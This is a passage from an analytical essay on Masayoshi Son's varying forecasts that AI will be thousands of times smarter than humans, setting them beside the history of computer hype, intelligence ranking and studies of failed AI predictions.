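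## Who makes the claim, to whom, and how it persuades

Good and Bostrom described vastly superior machines without giving a multiplier. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has given several, and the number has varied from speech to speech.

### Masayoshi Son's numbers

| Date | Audience | Multiplier | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Telecommunications conference, Barcelona | IQ 1,000 times as high | The average human |
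| October 2023 | SoftBank's business conference, Tokyo | 10 times as intelligent | All of humanity |
| June 2024 | SoftBank's shareholders | 10,000 times smarter | The most intelligent person |
| December 2025 | The president of South Korea | 10,000 times smarter | "Us" |

Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, reports the first forecast. A thousand times the average IQ of 100 would be 100,000, but other accounts of Son's forecasts that year gave 10,000. In the same speech, Son moved from IQ to computing power, joking that a pair of sneakers would have more of it than a person and that "we will be less than our shoes".

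The later multipliers can't even be ranked by size. Suppose, generously, that intelligence adds up across people. A machine 10 times as intelligent as all of humanity would then match 80 billion average people, and one 10,000 times as intelligent as the cleverest person would match 10,000 copies of that person. The two machines would be equal only if the cleverest person were as intelligent as eight million average people. If the cleverest person is less intelligent than that, "10 times" was the bigger claim.

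In Seoul in December 2025, Son explained where he gets the figure of 10,000. RTHK's *Prodigal Son bowled over by advanced AI catch* (2025) reports that he told President Lee Jae-myung the difference between the human brain and a goldfish's is "10,000 times", and that in future "we will become fish". The figure is possible as a ratio of neurons. People have about 86 billion, so a goldfish would need 8.6 million, which is believable for a small fish. The ratio would be 86,000 if a goldfish had a million neurons, and 860 if it had 100 million. But even an exact count would only compare neurons, and by the same method an elephant would be three times as intelligent as a human.

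In 2023 he had compared only people who refused to use AI to goldfish. "Do you want to be a goldfish?" he asked his audience, according to Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023). His listeners could avoid that fate by adopting AI. By 2025 he was comparing all humans to goldfish, whether or not they used AI.

Son assured Lee that people try to make their pets happy, and that a superintelligence wouldn't need to eat us because it doesn't eat protein. Lee laughed and said he was "a bit concerned now". He had reason to be, since owners rarely eat their goldfish but more often kill them through neglect, such as by forgetting to change the water.

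### What SoftBank had to sell

Son had money at stake on each occasion. SoftBank had bought the chip designer Arm in 2016, and Son was raising the $100 billion Vision Fund when he spoke in Barcelona. He gave his 2023 speech shortly after Arm listed on the stock market, while the Financial Times was reporting that SoftBank was looking for AI companies to invest in. By the time he met Lee, who had promised to make South Korea an AI power, SoftBank was a major backer of OpenAI.

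The shareholders who heard the 2024 forecast had seen SoftBank's flagship fund lose $27 billion in one financial year and $32 billion in the next, before making $4.6 billion in the third, according to *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024). Son described his whole career as an investor as a warm-up for AI and said he thought he was "born to realize ASI", or artificial superintelligence. A future gain of 10,000 times could make those losses look small to shareholders wondering whether to be patient.

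Companies that sell computers haven't always wanted them to seem intelligent. In the 1950s, cartoons showed bosses telling their staff to stop thinking because the firm now had an electronic brain. According to Penn State, the jokes reflected widespread anxiety about thinking machines, and the business-machine industry responded with a large public relations campaign that included testimony before Congress. Those companies had to reassure people who would work beside the machines, whereas Son was mostly addressing people who might profit from them. An investor may welcome a machine that can replace a thinking employee.

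### From fast arithmetic to a superior brain

Calling hardware a brain can turn a fact about the hardware into a claim about intelligence. C. Dianne Martin, a computer scientist, wrote in 1993 about the myth of the "awesome thinking machine" and later looked at how that myth began. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, examined 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947, which she found among the papers from a lawsuit. She concentrated on the headlines and noted the nouns, qualities and actions they used to describe the machine. "Brain" and "robot" recurred, and the usual qualities were speed, intelligence, infallibility and consciousness.

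Many of the headlines contained multipliers. On 15 February 1946 alone, newspapers announced that ENIAC was 1,000 times faster than other machines, that it did the work of 20,000 people, and that it had done 100 years of mathematics in two hours, which is about 440,000 times as fast as a person calculating day and night. These are all claims about arithmetic, but the Philadelphia Evening Bulletin's headline said that the machine "Thinks Faster than Einstein", who was famous for his theories in physics rather than for arithmetic.

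The headlines followed a press demonstration in which ENIAC calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, ten seconds less than the shell would take to land. Martin suggests that the demonstration was meant partly to answer scientists who considered ENIAC a waste of money, and to win support for its successor. But the War Department cautioned that ENIAC did not replace creative thinking. John Mauchly, one of its inventors, told a school pupil that a calculating machine can do only arithmetic, so the country would need more people with good mathematical training.

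Fifteen years later, Dause Bibby, the president of the computer manufacturer Remington Rand, was less careful. He repeated the saying that one top American physicist with a large computer could out-produce 1,000 Russian engineers. Like Ashby's IQ of a million, this multiplier applied to a person using a machine.

Martin argues that the early headlines shaped public opinion for decades. In surveys between 1963 and 1991, a significant number of people still agreed, for example, that computers can think as humans do. The surveys fit her argument but can't establish it, because people also learned about computers from films and work, and she did not study how readers in 1946 understood the headlines.

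Natale and Ballatore (2017), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, object that Martin makes journalists responsible for the exaggeration and scientists for correcting it. They looked at articles from the 1950s to the early 1970s in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*, where researchers wrote for a wider public. From about 1,800 articles, they chose around 100 per magazine to read closely.

Natale and Ballatore found researchers making the same comparisons as the newspapers. The mathematician John Kemeny, for example, wrote in 1955 that we can conceive of a mechanical counterpart for every human activity. In 1971 New Scientist titled a report "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling", although the robot only gained information about objects by touching them. They call this a discursive shift, in which a word carries its associations from one field to another. Son made a similar shift when he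 went from the size of a difference between brains to "10,000 times smarter".

Two magazines read mainly by experts are enough to show that scientists helped create the idea of the thinking machine and did not just try to restrain the press, though they can't establish what the general public believed.

### A better future and a familiar story

Natale and Ballatore also found that writers often answered doubts about present machines by describing future ones. In 1964, a contributor to New Scientist had no doubt that within twenty years a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts of cities. A forecast like this lets readers stay impressed by computers even if they admit that current ones are disappointing.

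Natale and Ballatore think that critics, who joined the discussion early, helped the idea persist. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a brain made of vacuum tubes would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara to run it. This was a good objection to vacuum tubes, but it also gave readers a memorable picture of an electronic brain. Disputes about multipliers can have the same effect, since someone who insists that machines will be only ten times as intelligent as people has already accepted that intelligence is a quantity that can be multiplied. Natale and Ballatore did not compare AI with a technology that nobody argued about, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

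Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks such forecasts appeal to people because the story is much older than computers. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular science books about robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both he found people who feel alienated from the world, hope for a new one, and expect new bodies to live in it. In the popular science books, the new world is virtual, and people reach it by copying their minds into machines. For his later book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and players of the online game Second Life. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, credits Moravec and Kurzweil with spreading the vision in the West and notes that other approaches to AI are common in Japan.

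Son, who is Japanese, fits the pattern only partly. He believes he was born for a purpose, and in 2016 he called the "singularity" inevitable. But the benefits he promised in 2023 were self-driving vehicles and scientific discoveries, not immortality. Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with machines, fits much better. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same dream among more recent enthusiasts.

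In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci considers whether the forecasts' resemblance to apocalyptic religion counts against them. He points out that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, which is a reason for doubt, but that Kurzweil and Moravec can cite real technological achievements. The achievements matter more, because a forecast can resemble a religious prophecy and still be true, and it should be judged on the evidence.

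### Ranking people by intelligence

A multiplier also requires a single scale for measuring minds, and people used such scales to justify power long before they applied them to machines. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) asks what people have used the concept of intelligence for, rather than what intelligence is. He combines historians' work on intelligence testing, eugenics and colonialism with research on the ethics of AI.

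His account begins with Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule the ideal state. Plato's pupil Aristotle went further and argued that some people are born to rule and others to be ruled, depending on how much reason they have. European writers later used the argument to justify colonies, and in the nineteenth century some of them tried to support it by measuring skulls. IQ tests later provided more convincing numbers. During the First World War, American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits, and in 1923 one of them, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank racial groups by intelligence. His book contributed to much stricter immigration laws, though he later admitted that the analysis was baseless.

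Cave suggests that this history affects how people in the West imagine superintelligence. If the more intelligent have always claimed the right to rule, a more intelligent machine sounds like a new master. He thinks this may also explain why the people most worried about superintelligence have often been affluent white men, who have long justified their position by claiming superior intelligence. Son's comparison with pets also assumes that the more intelligent machine will be the master, but he expects it to be kind.

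Cave also criticises the 2014 claim by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Anyone who believes this can easily conclude that a thousand times the intelligence would bring a thousand times the benefits. But Cave points out that even Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, thought achievement also required zeal and hard work.

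Cave offers his links between this history and AI as hypotheses and doesn't test them. They could explain why people fear superintelligent machines, but they don't show that the fear is mistaken. A machine that could take control of a power station would be dangerous even if nobody thought it had a right to rule.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Researchers have checked the dates in many past predictions about AI, but not the multipliers. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The predictions often differed by fifty years, and about a third of them placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death,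 which gives little support to the joke that forecasters expect human-level AI just in time to save them from dying.

The paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so they counted Kurzweil and Good each as both an expert and a non-expert. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

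Armstrong also sorted the forecasters by field. Among people working on artificial general intelligence, 54 per cent of predictions gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 47 per cent among futurists. The people most committed to building such machines therefore seem to have been more optimistic than their colleagues, although the data are sparse.

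In 2017 Son expected computers to exceed human intelligence within 30 years, and in 2023 he expected it in less than ten. This moved his latest date from 2047 to 2033, whereas the old pattern was for predicted dates to stay about twenty years away.

Armstrong and Sotala stress that experts judge best when they soon find out whether they were right. People who predict a date eventually get that feedback, but they may never get it for a multiplier. If a superintelligence arrives in 2033, nobody will be able to show that it is only 6,000 times smarter than humans, rather than the multiple Son predicted.

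The record of failed predictions needs checking too. Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI for a charitable foundation and then looked up many of the original forecasts. He concluded that hype was greatest between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate it. One of his examples is the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's famous 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face.

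This only partly excuses Simon. He was describing comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do what they are relatively best at, even if someone else could do every task better. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him. Simon could therefore have meant his claim about machines literally and still expected people to have jobs.

The 1970 *Life* article, with its machine of "incalculable" powers, is a clearer case. Muehlhauser quotes Bert Raphael, one of the researchers it described, who said that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Most specialists evidently did not believe what it told readers. In a survey two years later, only 27 per cent of 67 British and American computer scientists expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years,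 and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50.

Muehlhauser also warns that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts he examined came from three groups, one of them a close circle of futurists from the 1990s. These forecasts are a poor sample of what experts thought. We therefore can't dismiss a new forecast just by saying that experts have always promised intelligent machines within a few years.

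### Since 2023

When Son made his forecast in October 2023, Fortune reported it alongside the views of people who doubted that AI would advance so fast. Nick Clegg of Meta had said that summer that many current systems were "quite stupid". Christina Maher, a neuroscientist at the University of Sydney, thought AI was unlikely to reach human level "anytime soon" because models had not yet learned human traits such as critical reasoning.

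Three years later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used it as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could schedule, because it would take insight as well as effort. They were right that the timing was hard to predict, and the proof came more than 20 years earlier than Terence Tao had speculated.

Son had also predicted that AI would produce advances worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030. In 2024, two of the three chemistry laureates won for a 2020 AI system that predicts protein shapes, so Son was arguably predicting something that had already happened. Elon Musk's warning that AI could be "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025 has held up less well, because leading models in 2026 were still much worse than people at counting tangled loops.

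AI has now helped solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so anyone who thought in 2023 that this was too much to expect within a few years was wrong. This should make us slower to dismiss forecasts of superintelligence, including Son's. But it doesn't support his multipliers, because a machine could have helped find the proof whether it was ten times or 10,000 times as intelligent as a mathematician.

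### Salesmanship or shorthand

Son's multipliers can easily look like salesmanship. He used them while raising a fund, looking for deals and asking shareholders for patience, and he changed both the number and the comparison without explaining why. A fund manager who said that her fund would beat the average investor tenfold, and later that it would beat the best investor 10,000-fold, would have to show her calculations.

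However, having something to sell doesn't show that Son is insincere. An investor who really expected superintelligence would buy AI companies and tell everyone about it, and so would one who only wanted to raise the price of his shares. People also use multipliers in warnings. Fredkin argued that an owner could not control a machine a million times smarter than himself, and Meta's Alexandr Wang used "1000x smarter" in a warning about losing control, although his company sells AI.

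These speakers may be using the number as shorthand for a difference so large that the machine would be another kind of mind. They have no way to measure that difference, and "a thousand times" sounds more definite than "very much". If so, they are exaggerating as people ordinarily do, not lying. This would explain why Son could go from 1,000 to 10,000 without seeming to notice that he had changed his forecast.

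Son presented his figure in Seoul as if somebody had measured it, whereas I. J. Good's "megakeynes" was openly a guess. Son stated the gap between people and goldfish as a fact and used it to support his forecast, so it was more than a figure of speech. The shorthand reading probably explains what he believes, and he may keep giving a number because he needs to persuade investors and governments.

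Even as honest shorthand, the multiplier describes a difference in kind poorly, because multiplying gives more of the same thing. Ten thousand goldfish have about as many neurons as a person, but none of them can do algebra. If Son means that a superintelligence would understand things we can't, as we understand things a goldfish can't, he would make that point better with the goldfish comparison alone.
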